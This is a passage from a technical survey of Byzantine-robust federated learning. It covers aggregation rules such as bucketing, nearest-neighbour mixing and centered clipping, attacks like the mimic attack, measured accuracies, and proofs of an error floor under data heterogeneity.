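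RESAM combines worker momentum with any rule F that satisfies

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two updates in S)

for every set S of n − f updates, where x̄_S is their mean. The coefficient λ differs from κ in that it uses the largest distance between honest updates instead of their variance. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved convergence without an error floor for any such rule and any f below n/2, again with identically distributed data. Unlike the analysis of centered clipping, this does not stop at 10% Byzantine clients.

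With 25 clients, of whom 5 are Byzantine, no rule can have a λ below 0.25. In a large model, the proven values are 0.5 for minimum diameter averaging, 2.0 for the geometric median, 2.2 for the trimmed mean and 5.6 for the coordinate-wise median. Minimum diameter averaging averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, which requires checking every group of that size. This example has 53,130 such groups, but 100 clients with f = 10 would give about 17 trillion.

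Without an attack (f = 0), λ is zero for minimum diameter averaging and the trimmed mean, so their guarantees match that of averaging. It is 2 for the geometric median and a variant of Krum, and their bounds get worse as more clients join. The choice of measure may partly explain this, since the largest distance between honest updates tends to grow with the number of updates.

In the proof, raising β brings the honest clients' messages closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. The theorem ties β to the learning rate to balance these two effects, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis.

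Farhadkhani and colleagues then did 7,560 training runs on three image datasets. With momentum at β = 0.99 and five Byzantine clients (out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR10), the resilient rules all reached accuracies similar to training without an attack, even though their values of λ were very different. Without momentum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did serious damage. Centered clipping at β = 0.99 resisted that attack, however, but did much worse under label flipping, although it performed well at β = 0.9. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) also analyses worker momentum followed by a robust rule.

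### The best batch size under attack

With momentum of 0.9, gradient noise can still be large enough for an attacker to exploit. In *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2023) combined momentum with larger batches while keeping the total number of gradient computations fixed, so larger batches meant fewer model updates.

They minimised an upper bound on the error and found that the best batch size B* grows as

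B* ∝ (σ⁴ · C · f(1 + cf)/(n − f))^(1/3)

for a fixed number of clients. C is the total number of gradients that honest clients compute, and c is a constant of the aggregation rule. The formula gives zero when f = 0, which Yang and colleagues warn against taking literally. With eight clients, it predicts that the best batch size roughly doubles when the number of attackers rises from one to three.

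Their experiments agree reasonably well with this. Eight clients trained a CIFAR10 classifier for 160 passes through the data, with β = 0.9 and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. With three attackers instead of one, the best batch size was two or four times as large, depending on the rule. The table shows accuracy in percent for two batch sizes.

| Rule | No attack, batch 32 | No attack, batch 512 | 3 of 8 Byzantine, batch 32 | 3 of 8 Byzantine, batch 512 |
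|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 91.1 | 86.2 | 38.6 | 83.4 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 88.2 | 63.1 | 87.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92.3 | 87.3 | 33.1 | 83.3 |
| Centered clipping | 92.5 | 88.8 | 72.8 | 87.5 |

An operator who chooses batches of 512 loses about four to five percentage points of accuracy if nobody attacks, but gains between 15 and 50 points if three clients do. The larger batches also need only a sixteenth as many rounds, which is a considerable advantage where communication is slow. However, a phone with a few dozen examples cannot supply a batch of 512. With three attackers using inner-product manipulation, Krum's accuracy was 10% at every batch size, no better than guessing.

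Yang and colleagues recovered some of the accuracy lost to large batches by dividing the aggregated momentum by its length, so that only the learning rate sets the length of each step. This raised the best accuracy of the geometric median from 87.6% to 89.1% under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and from 84.1% to 90.0% under inner-product manipulation. Without an attack, the best accuracies hardly changed.

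### Variance reduction

Momentum averages out noise gradually, but a client can also remove most of it by computing how its gradient changes from one model to the next. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, built a method called Byz-VR-MARINA on this idea. After each step of the model:

1. The server makes a random choice that applies to all clients. With a small probability p, every honest client computes its gradient on all its data and sends it.
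2. Otherwise, each honest client draws a batch and computes the batch's gradient at both the new and the previous model. It sends the difference, which it can compress.
3. In the second case, the server adds its previous result to each difference.
4. The server applies a robust rule to these gradient estimates.

Computing the gradients at both models on the same examples cancels most of the noise in their difference. The client whose data points are 1 and 7 computes the gradient w − 1 or w − 7. If w moves from 0 to 0.5, the gradient changes by 0.5 whichever point the client draws, so the difference has no noise. For most losses the difference depends on the examples, but the variation shrinks as the two models get closer.

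In theory, Byz-VR-MARINA converges much faster than robust training with worker momentum. To reduce the gradient norm by a factor of ten, it needs about 100 times as many rounds, while training with worker momentum needs up to 10,000 times as many. The theory assumes that each client has a finite dataset and can go through all of it.

The rounds with full gradients require much more computation. Suppose each client has 1,000 examples and uses batches of 50. With p = 1/20, a typical choice in the theory, an ordinary round requires 100 gradient computations per client and a full-gradient round requires 1,000. The average is 145 per round, nearly three times as many as with plain batches of 50. A slow phone may also delay every client in a full-gradient round.

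Some variance-reduction methods can lose their benefit when combined with a robust rule. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that Byrd-SAGA, an earlier method using the geometric median, has a much worse guarantee than the corresponding non-robust method, even when all clients are honest. Its analysis relies on unbiased gradient estimates, but the geometric median is biased. Byz-VR-MARINA avoids this problem, and its guarantee without attackers matches that of its non-robust counterpart.

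In the main experiment, four honest clients and one Byzantine client trained a logistic regression model. Every client had the entire dataset, which is the most favourable case for Byz-VR-MARINA. The method's error fell by a roughly constant factor per round under all the attacks tested. Neither ordinary robust training nor robust training with momentum achieved this. The paper gives curves instead of final values.

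With heterogeneous data, its error bound retains a floor proportional to (f/n) · G²/p. Rare full-gradient rounds save computation but weaken the guarantee, since the floor is 20 times as high at p = 1/20 as at p = 1. Researchers still combine these techniques, as in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026).

### Byzantine-robust Muon

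In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) extended the normalised steps of Yang and colleagues to Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024 that is now popular for training language models. A neural network layer's parameters usually form a matrix, and so does their update. Muon replaces the update with a nearby matrix that changes the layer equally strongly in every direction, so a few dominant directions do not determine the whole step. In the robust version, clients send running averages of their gradients, and the server combines them with a robust rule before applying Muon's transformation.

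Malinovsky and colleagues analysed this method for heterogeneous data. In their bound on the average length of the gradient, the noise terms shrink in proportion to √(1 − β) for β close to 1, but a further term does not:

4c · (f̂/n) · ζ

ζ corresponds to G, measured in a norm suited to matrices, and c depends on the aggregation rule. Momentum cannot reduce this term because the clients' true gradients differ in every round. The bound is also pessimistic, since c · f̂/n can be 1/2 or more in the worst case, even if f̂ is a small share of the clients.

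The experiments used CIFAR10 with strongly heterogeneous data across 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. After 500 rounds with β = 0.9, Muon reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under an attack that adapts to the training. The next best optimiser, which uses only the sign of each parameter's update, reached 41.3% under the same attack. Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell much further than its overall accuracy, from 72.4% to 25.1%.

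Most of this advantage came from faster training, not from better resistance to attack. A comparable method that normalises each layer's update without Muon's transformation reached only 50.8% after 500 rounds with no attacker. When Malinovsky and colleagues started both methods from the same well-trained model and trained for 200 more rounds, Muon lost only 0.8 percentage points less than the other method under one attack and 1.9 points less under another. The 0.8-point difference was within statistical uncertainty.

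Replacing averaging with a robust rule, an approximate geometric median, made a large difference against a strong attack, in which the attacker tried four forged messages against the server's rule before choosing one. Under this attack, Muon's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the median. Against milder attacks, averaging did as well as the median or better.

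Heterogeneity still limited the results. With eight of the 25 clients using inner-product manipulation, Muon reached 69.1% on strongly heterogeneous data, 86.9% on moderately heterogeneous data and 90.1% when the clients' data were nearly alike.

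## Robust rules when clients hold different data, 2020–2023

Worker momentum makes each honest client's messages vary less from round to round, but clients with different data still send different updates. Krum and the median rules favour the largest group of similar updates, so they can ignore the same minority of honest clients in every round. In their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that these rules then lose accuracy even when every client is honest.

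### Accuracy lost without an attacker

For the digit test from the introduction, Karimireddy and colleagues used a very uneven mix of MNIST images. Each digit was about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. They sorted the images by digit and split the sorted list equally among the clients. About half the clients therefore held only the most common digit, and another quarter held only the second most common.

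The coordinate-wise median fell to 80.4%. In the same test, Krum reached 89.9% and the geometric median 82.6% after 4,500 rounds, though both had scored about 98% or more when every client drew from the same mixture. The test images had the same imbalance as the training images, so a model that recognises only the three most common digits scores about 87%. The coordinate-wise median's score therefore means that its model had learned almost nothing about the other seven digits.

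For a simpler example, suppose 11 honest clients report 1 and 10 honest clients report −1. The mean is 0.05, but Krum and both medians return 1.

Centered clipping shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them, so every client keeps some influence. It matched averaging at 98.78% accuracy, but Karimireddy and colleagues used a clipping radius of 10, which may have left most updates unchanged.

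Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, found similar failures in a broader comparison of eight rules under five attacks. They tested each rule both with clients that send single gradients and with clients that take several local steps. Every rule lost significant accuracy when the clients' data differed, and some failed even without Byzantine clients. Their own rule, one of the eight, groups similar updates and limits their length. It withstood most attacks when clients' data were identically distributed, but it also lost accuracy on heterogeneous data.

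Li and colleagues also included a weak form of inner-product manipulation, in which each Byzantine client sends −0.5 times the honest mean. With 20% of clients Byzantine, this shrinks the average to 70% of the honest mean but doesn't change its direction, so a server that averages still makes progress. The same attack reversed the direction of the output of several robust rules.

### The mimic attack

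An attacker can produce this kind of failure even when all the digits are equally common. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, every Byzantine client copies the update of one honest client. The copies are identical to the original, so no filter can distinguish them from it. During the first pass through the data, the attackers find the direction in which honest updates vary most. They then copy the client whose updates lie farthest along that direction.

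Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 25 clients, including five Byzantine clients that copied one honest client. Each honest client held images of only one or two digits. Averaging counted the copied update six times out of 25, which did little harm, and accuracy was 92.7%. Accuracy was 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% with Krum. Krum scores each update by its distance to its 18 nearest neighbours, and five of those distances are zero for the copied update, so Krum tends to select it. When all clients drew data from the same mixture, every rule scored above 90%, because copying a typical client does not distort the result.

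### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a pre-aggregation step that makes the updates more alike before a robust rule compares them:

1. The server shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
4. It applies an ordinary robust rule, such as Krum or the median, to the bucket averages.

With the 21 clients above and s = 2, most buckets contain both 1s and −1s. In more than 99.9% of shuffles, the median of the bucket averages is 0, which is close to the true mean of 0.05.

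Like bucketing, Chen, Su and Xu's geometric median of means averages within groups, but they used it for clients with identically distributed data. Bucketing reshuffles the clients every round, so the same honest client does not always end up in a bucket outweighed by the others.

Averaging updates in buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can also grow by a factor of s. If 10% of the clients are Byzantine, up to 20% of buckets of two are bad, and up to 40% of buckets of four. In theory, the best bucket size is the largest that keeps this share within the rule's limit, which Karimireddy and colleagues put at just under a quarter for Krum and just under a half for the medians. If the server knew there were no attackers, it could put every client in one bucket, which is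 plain averaging.

The table shows accuracy on heterogeneous data, in percent, with and without buckets of two.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
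| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

The columns with and without the attack cannot be compared, because the mimic tests used balanced digits and stopped after 600 rounds. Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy for the geometric median, but Krum still fell 5.5 percentage points short of averaging with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centered clipping for practical use, or the geometric median with bucketing and momentum when a good clipping radius is hard to find.

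They also counted how often Krum selected each client when a few of 20 clients flipped their labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always chose a Byzantine client. With buckets of two or three, it used the clients much more evenly.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing relies on chance. Honest updates become more alike on average, but an unlucky shuffle can leave them far apart or spread the attackers over many buckets. *Fixing by Mixing* replaced the shuffle with a deterministic step called nearest-neighbour mixing, or NNM:

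1. For each update, the server finds the n − f̂ nearest updates, counting the update itself.
2. It averages them.
3. It replaces the original update with this average.
4. It applies an ordinary robust rule to the n averages.

In the introduction's example, eight of the ten honest clients report 0 and two report 10, so the mean is 2 and the median is 0. With f̂ = 1, NNM replaces each update with the average of its nine nearest updates, including itself. Each 0 becomes 10/9, or 1.11, because its nine nearest updates include one of the 10s. Each 10 becomes 20/9, or 2.22. The median of the new values is 1.11, so its squared error relative to the original mean falls from 4 to 0.79. Buckets of two would not have helped, since at most two of the five buckets could contain a 10 and the median would stay at 0.

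If the operator sets f̂ = 2, NNM averages eight updates at a time. It then averages each of the eight 0s only with the other 0s, so the median is again 0. A server designed to tolerate two attackers cannot safely count two unusual clients, even if they agree with each other. If f̂ = 0, NNM replaces every update with the overall mean.

Mixing also adds some of the averaging that Krum lacks. When all six clients of the earlier example are honest and one reports (9, 9), Krum alone has a squared error of 13. With NNM and f̂ = 1, four of the six updates become (3, 3), Krum returns that value, and the error falls to 2.

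The server must compute the distance between every pair of updates, so the amount of computation grows with n², as it does for Krum. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) consider this too much for large federations.

### Robustness coefficients of the standard rules

*Fixing by Mixing* also introduced the robustness coefficient κ, the worst-case ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance of the honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues later bounded κ for Multi-Krum.

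The coefficient sets a limit on the error floor. Suppose clients compute gradients on all their data, so there is no gradient noise, and B² is zero. After T rounds, the squared length of the average honest gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L · (initial loss − minimum loss)/T

where L again bounds how fast the gradient changes. The second term vanishes with more rounds, but the first does not. With batches and worker momentum, the paper proves a similar result in expectation, with a larger constant in front of κG².

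The table gives the upper bounds that *Fixing by Mixing* proves for κ, with f̂ = f. The version of Krum the paper analyses counts slightly more neighbours than the original.

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | n = 100, f = 1 | n = 100, f = 10 | n = 20, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.67 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.06 | 6.75 | 8.00 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 7.11 |
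| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 4.08 | 5.06 | 7.11 |

The trimmed mean's bound shrinks towards zero as attackers become rarer, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. However few attackers there are, the bound for Krum stays above 6 and the bounds for the medians stay above 4. A better proof could lower those numbers but not bring them to zero, because when honest clients form two equal groups, a single Byzantine client can decide which group determines the output.

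### What the NNM bound proves

NNM can give Krum and the medians a coefficient that also shrinks with the share of attackers. Mixing draws the honest updates together but may shift their mean. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the remaining variance and the squared shift together are at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. A rule with coefficient κ therefore has a new coefficient κ′ after NNM, with

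κ′ ≤ 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

For Krum with 100 clients and one attacker, the upper bound on κ falls from 6.06 to 8 × 7.06/99 ≈ 0.57 under the formula. With 20 clients and four attackers, it rises from 8 to 32 × 9/16 = 18.

Both numbers are upper bounds on the worst-case error, and the actual error may be far below either. The larger number therefore does not mean that NNM more than doubles Krum's error. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, the proof is too loose to show any benefit from NNM.

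Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that NNM improves the bound only if

f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ)

The right-hand side is always below 1/9, so the formula cannot show an improvement once more than about 11% of clients are Byzantine. For Krum, the limit is just under 10%. The trimmed mean's bound gets worse with NNM at any share of attackers. The condition limits what the proof can show, and experiments with larger fractions of attackers contradict Wang and colleagues' inference that NNM helps against only a small fraction.

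### Measured accuracy with NNM

*Fixing by Mixing* compared bucketing and NNM on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine. The clients' data differed strongly, and honest clients used momentum of 0.9. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy, in percent, across five attacks. Averaging reached 98.0% accuracy without attackers.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
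| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

At these numbers of clients, NNM worsens Krum's proved bound from 8.7 to 23.8, yet it raised Krum's lowest accuracy by 60 percentage points. The trimmed mean gained more than 50 points, although its bound also got worse. The paper acknowledges that worst-case analysis doesn't explain the improvement and suggests that an average-case analysis might.

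NNM was not best against every attack. Under *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% accuracy alone but 81.3% with NNM. When Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their updates, the geometric median reached 91.3% with bucketing and 86.3% with NNM. Each figure is the highest accuracy a model reached during 800 rounds, so a model whose accuracy rose and later collapsed would still score highly.

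NNM's developers chose the methods it was compared with, and their setting was hard for bucketing. With buckets of two, four attackers can spoil four of the nine buckets, one short of a majority. That share is far above the quarter that Karimireddy and colleagues' theory allows for Krum, although their own mimic test also exceeded this limit. The comparison also omitted centered clipping, which had done best in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests.

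On CIFAR10, with two attackers among 17 clients, NNM clearly beat bucketing under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Both methods produced usable models under label flipping. When the clients' data differed only mildly, aggregation rules combined with NNM learned almost as fast as averaging did without attackers.

### Synthetic updates

Four later defences handle heterogeneous data in different ways. Their developers all report better results than with the rules they chose for comparison, though Wang and colleagues claim this only for most cases.

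Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, keep the median and the trimmed mean but add artificial updates to their input. Their method, FoundationFL, appeared in January 2025 and works as follows:

1. The server records the largest and the smallest value that any client sent for each parameter.
2. It measures each update's distance from the vector of largest values and from the vector of smallest values, and takes the shorter distance as the update's score.
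3. It makes several copies of the update with the highest score.
4. It applies the median or the trimmed mean to the clients' updates and the copies together.

In the six-client example with a forged update of (1, 1), the honest update (4, 2) has the highest score. With three copies of it, the coordinate-wise median returns (4, 2), which has a squared error of 2, compared with 1.25 without copies.

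The copies lower the variance of the input, but only by giving one client extra votes, much as the mimic attack does. Five mimics among 25 clients give one update six votes out of 25. FoundationFL with 25 clients and 12 copies gives one update 13 votes out of 37. The chosen client can change from round to round, so the distortion is less persistent than in a mimic attack. But with heterogeneous data, the server may repeatedly favour clients with typical data.

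Fang and colleagues aimed for FoundationFL to match averaging's test error when nobody attacks. They tested it on six datasets under 12 attacks, compared it with ten other aggregation rules, and report that it significantly outperformed existing methods. Erbani and colleagues object that its scoring treats extreme values as a sign of an attack. Honest clients with unusual data also send extreme values, while attackers using *A Little Is Enough* deliberately avoid them.

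### Weighted loss

Erbani and colleagues change what honest clients compute, so that their updates differ less before they reach the server. Their method, WoLA, dates from June 2025 and deals with clients that hold the same kinds of examples in different proportions. A client's gradient is approximately the sum of the average gradients for each class, weighted by the share of each class in its data. WoLA replaces these local shares with a common target:

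1. The server estimates the label proportions of all the data, from prior knowledge or from proportions that the clients report.
2. It sends these target proportions to every client once, before training.
3. Each client gives more weight to errors on classes that are rarer in its own data than in the target, and less weight to errors on classes that are more common.

Suppose the average gradient is 1 for pictures of cats and −1 for pictures of dogs. One client has 90 cats and 10 dogs, and another has 10 cats and 90 dogs. Their ordinary gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. To match a target of half cats and half dogs, the first client multiplies its cat errors by 0.56 and its dog errors by 5. The second swaps these weights, and both clients report a gradient of 0.

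This weighting removes heterogeneity without discarding any client, so in principle it need not reduce accuracy when every client is honest. However, it makes gradients noisier, because ten pictures determine half of the first client's gradient. It also cannot help when a client has no examples of a class. In Karimireddy and colleagues' MNIST tests, most clients held a single digit, so no weighting could have produced gradients for the other nine from their data.

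WoLA needs no clean data on the server and no estimate of f. Clients may have to reveal their label proportions, which can be sensitive for a hospital, and Byzantine clients can lie about theirs. Erbani and colleagues argue that such lies have limited influence. They report that WoLA significantly outperformed existing methods, and that bucketing and NNM became much less effective when the share of attackers was high.

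### Learned weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server learn how much each client should count. Most robust rules that remove suspicious clients give equal weight to the rest, which may leave some labels underrepresented. Their method, FedLAW, from November 2025, adjusts the weights during training:

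1. The server sends out the model, and clients return their gradients.
2. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends out the trial model.
3. Clients return their losses and gradients at the trial model.
4. The server raises the weight of clients whose original gradients agree with the combined gradient at the trial model, and lowers the weight of clients that report high losses.
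5. It keeps only a fixed number of clients with the largest weights, caps each weight and makes the weights add up to one.
6. It repeats the step from the original model with the new weights.

Each update of the model therefore takes two rounds of communication. Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW was more accurate than competing methods for the same total number of communication rounds, because it needed fewer updates. They designed it for small groups of permanent participants such as hospitals or banks.

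The objective can exclude honest clients even without an attack. Suppose the server keeps two of the three clients with averages 2, 4 and 9, and weights them equally. The pair 2 and 4 can reach an average loss of 0.5, while the next best pair, 4 and 9, can only reach 3.1. The server therefore gets the lowest loss by dropping the client with average 9 and training to w = 3, although the best model for all three is w = 5. A client with rare or difficult data is also likely to have a high loss. Byzantine clients can report any loss, so the defence against a falsely low one depends on the cap and on the comparison of gradients.

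Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW on two datasets against five attacks and found that it consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with, especially when clients' data differed greatly and there were many attackers. In one MNIST test with 40% of clients Byzantine, the weights FedLAW gave attackers stayed close to zero, while those it gave honest clients settled at stable values.

### Truncated-quadratic loss

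Wang and colleagues returned to centered clipping in July 2026. They proved that it can tolerate any share of Byzantine clients below one half, where Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee had stopped at about 10%. With δ = f/n, its coefficient is at most

κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

which is 1.0 for 10% Byzantine clients and 4.0 for 20%. The proof requires a clipping radius based on the spread of the honest updates and their distance from the current estimate, neither of which the server can observe directly.

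They also showed that clipping leaves a bias. A distant forged update still shifts the result towards itself by τ/n, and when all the forged updates shift it in the same direction, repeating the procedure does not remove the error. In their example, with ten honest updates around (0, 0) and nine forged ones around (10, 10), centered clipping moves away from the honest mean even when it starts there.

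The truncated-quadratic rule, TQ, ignores any update farther than τ from the current estimate and counts the others in full. The table compares one pass of each rule on the six-client example, starting from (2, 2). The errors are squared distances from the honest mean.

| Radius τ | Clipping, (−45, −45) forged | TQ, (−45, −45) forged | Clipping, (9, 9) honest | TQ, (9, 9) honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
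| 3 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.19 | 6.14 |
| 10 | 3.62 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

With a radius of 10, TQ removes the forged update and keeps every honest one. With a radius of 3, it discards two honest updates, whereas clipping would have kept part of their influence. A radius wide enough to include clients with unusual data therefore matters more for TQ than for clipping. But a wide radius helps an attacker, because a forged update just inside it counts as much as an honest one.

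Wang and colleagues show how to estimate the radius and report that TQ was more robust than competing rules in most of their tests. They mention language-model fine-tuning as an application of federated learning, but their experiments used small images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10.

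## Proofs of an unavoidable error, 2022–2026

Mixing, clipping and reweighting all leave some error when honest clients hold different data. Between 2022 and 2026, theorists worked out how much of that error no method can remove. Their central argument starts from the fact that the server cannot tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

### Ten clients and two explanations

Suppose ten clients each report one number. Three report 1 and seven report 0, and the server uses a rule built to tolerate three attackers. Two explanations fit these reports:

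- **The three clients that reported 1 are Byzantine.** The seven honest clients all report 0, so their mean and their variance are both 0. The robustness coefficient κ limits a rule's squared error to κ times this variance, so the rule must return exactly 0.
- **Three of the clients that reported 0 are Byzantine.** The honest clients report three 1s and four 0s, with a mean of 3/7 and a variance of 12/49.

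The rule receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 in both. In the second case its squared error is (3/7)² = 9/49, which is 3/4 of the variance. So no rule can have a κ below 3/4 with ten clients and three attackers.

The same calculation with f clients reporting 1 and n − f reporting 0 gives a minimum of f/(n − 2f), which *Fixing by Mixing* established in 2023. For 100 clients, this minimum is 0.01 with one attacker, 0.125 with ten and 2 with forty.

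### From one round to a finished model

Further rounds do not help the server, because both explanations still fit everything it receives. For example, suppose each of the ten clients has the loss (μ/2)(w − a)², where μ is, as before, the rate at which the loss curves upwards, and a is 1 for three clients and 0 for the other seven. In every round, the three clients report μ(w − 1) and the seven report μw, because the Byzantine clients compute their gradients just as honest clients with the same value of a would.

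The best model is w = 0 under the first explanation and w = 3/7 under the second. Any method the server uses produces the same model in both cases. The server's safest choice is the midpoint, w = 3/14, where the loss exceeds its minimum by about 0.023μ under both explanations.

The heterogeneity G² is 12μ²/49 under the second explanation, so this excess loss equals (1/8) · (3/4) · G²/μ. G² is divided by μ because, for the same difference in gradients, a smaller μ puts the clients' best models farther apart. If two clients' gradients always differ by 1, their best models are 1 apart when μ = 1 but 10 apart when μ = 0.1. A model that misses by the whole distance has an excess loss of 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

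In the 2022 version of their work on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind. For any method there are problems on which the excess loss stays at or above the order of

(f/n) · G²/μ

however long training runs. The floor for memoryless rules has the same form, with σ² in place of G², but a server could escape that one by recording who sent what. Here a record is useless, because the Byzantine clients send consistent messages from the first round to the last. Larger batches and worker momentum do not help either, since the example contains no gradient noise.

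### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues extended the argument to heterogeneity that grows with the average gradient, which the constant B² measures. They found that this kind of disagreement raises the minimum error and also lowers the share of attackers that any method can survive. For strongly convex losses, an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of ε only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and

ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

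The breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), which is one half when B² = 0, one third when B² = 1 and one fifth when B² = 3. When B² = 0, the error bound equals the excess loss in the ten-client example.

The table gives the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 100 clients.

| B² | Breakdown point | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 19 | f = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.010 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.44 | 3.0 |
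| 3 | 20% | 0.011 | 0.200 | 3.8 | no limit on the error |

With one attacker, B² hardly matters. Its effect becomes large only as the share of attackers approaches the breakdown point.

An example with three clients shows where the one third comes from. In the regression problem from the introduction, where B² = 1 and G² = 0, one client's gradient is w and the other's is always 0, because its data point has no bearing on w. Now add a Byzantine client that reports w − 100. The best model is w = 0 if the client reporting w − 100 is lying, but w = 100 if the client reporting w is lying. The zero gradient is consistent with both cases, and the Byzantine client could have used any number in place of 100, so the possible error is unlimited even though two of the three clients are honest.

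With three uninformative honest clients for each informative one, B² is 3 and a single attacker among five clients is enough to make training break down. In examples like these, training breaks down once there are as many attackers as informative honest clients, however many uninformative ones take part.

Allouah and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their proof. One group of f clients has a steep loss centred on a point z, a second group of f has an equally steep loss centred on 0, and the remaining clients have a much flatter loss, also centred on 0. Either steep group could be the Byzantine one. The flatter the remaining clients' losses, the farther z can be from 0 without violating the heterogeneity condition. At or above the breakdown point, z can be arbitrarily far from 0.

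They also show that if every client's loss is convex, the condition holds with B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss and μ is the minimum curvature of their average. When L_max is ten times μ, this gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point of 1/21, or just under 5%. The formula gives only an upper estimate of B², and the theorem describes the hardest problems with given values of G and B, so a particular federation may tolerate many more attackers.

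### How close robust gradient descent comes

A lower bound is more informative if some method nearly reaches it. Allouah and colleagues analysed gradient descent in which clients compute gradients on all their data and the server combines them with a rule of coefficient κ. If κB² is below 1, the average squared length of the honest gradient over T rounds is at most

κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L · (initial loss − minimum loss)/((1 − κB²)T)

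where L bounds how fast the gradient changes.

A short calculation explains the first term. When the honest gradient has length g, the honest updates have a variance of up to G² + B²g², so the rule's squared error can be as large as κ(G² + B²g²). Training can stall when this error cancels the gradient, at g² = κ(G² + B²g²). Solving for g² gives a floor of κG²/(1 − κB²). With κ = 0.25 and B² = 2, the floor is 0.5G², twice its value at B² = 0. If κB² reaches 1, the equation has no solution for any positive G², because the permitted error is larger than the gradient at every point.

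For a rule with the smallest possible coefficient, f/(n − 2f), the first term becomes f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G², which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor of four.

Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reached this coefficient. Nearest-neighbour mixing can bring the coefficients of several rules to the right order of magnitude, which gives an error of the optimal order but not the optimal breakdown point. With 100 clients and ten attackers, for example, a rule with the best possible coefficient would work for any B² below 8, while the trimmed mean's proved coefficient of 0.84 only covers values below about 1.2.

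Heterogeneity also slows the guaranteed convergence, because the second term of the bound contains 1 − κB². If κB² is 0.5, that term takes twice as many rounds to shrink to a given size as it would if κB² were 0. Allouah and colleagues observed such a slowdown in training, but left open whether it is unavoidable for every robust method.

They looked for the breakdown point by training a simple digit classifier on MNIST. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their gradients. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed when there were four or more Byzantine clients, which is over a quarter of the total.

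A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, so the theory could explain failures when well under half the clients are attackers. The experiment does not confirm this explanation, because it tested four rules with the same mixing step, and another method might have withstood a larger share of attackers.

A second experiment compared the theoretical error bound with the measured error for a linear regression with 20 honest clients and between one and 19 attackers. The two curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale. But when more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss before training, so it gave no useful guarantee. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in their proof.

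### The minimum amount of computation

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) derived limits on both the error floor and the work needed to reach it in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. They split the final gradient length into a floor and a remainder ε, which shrinks as clients compute more gradients. Their analysis uses the fixed bound G² and sets B² to zero.

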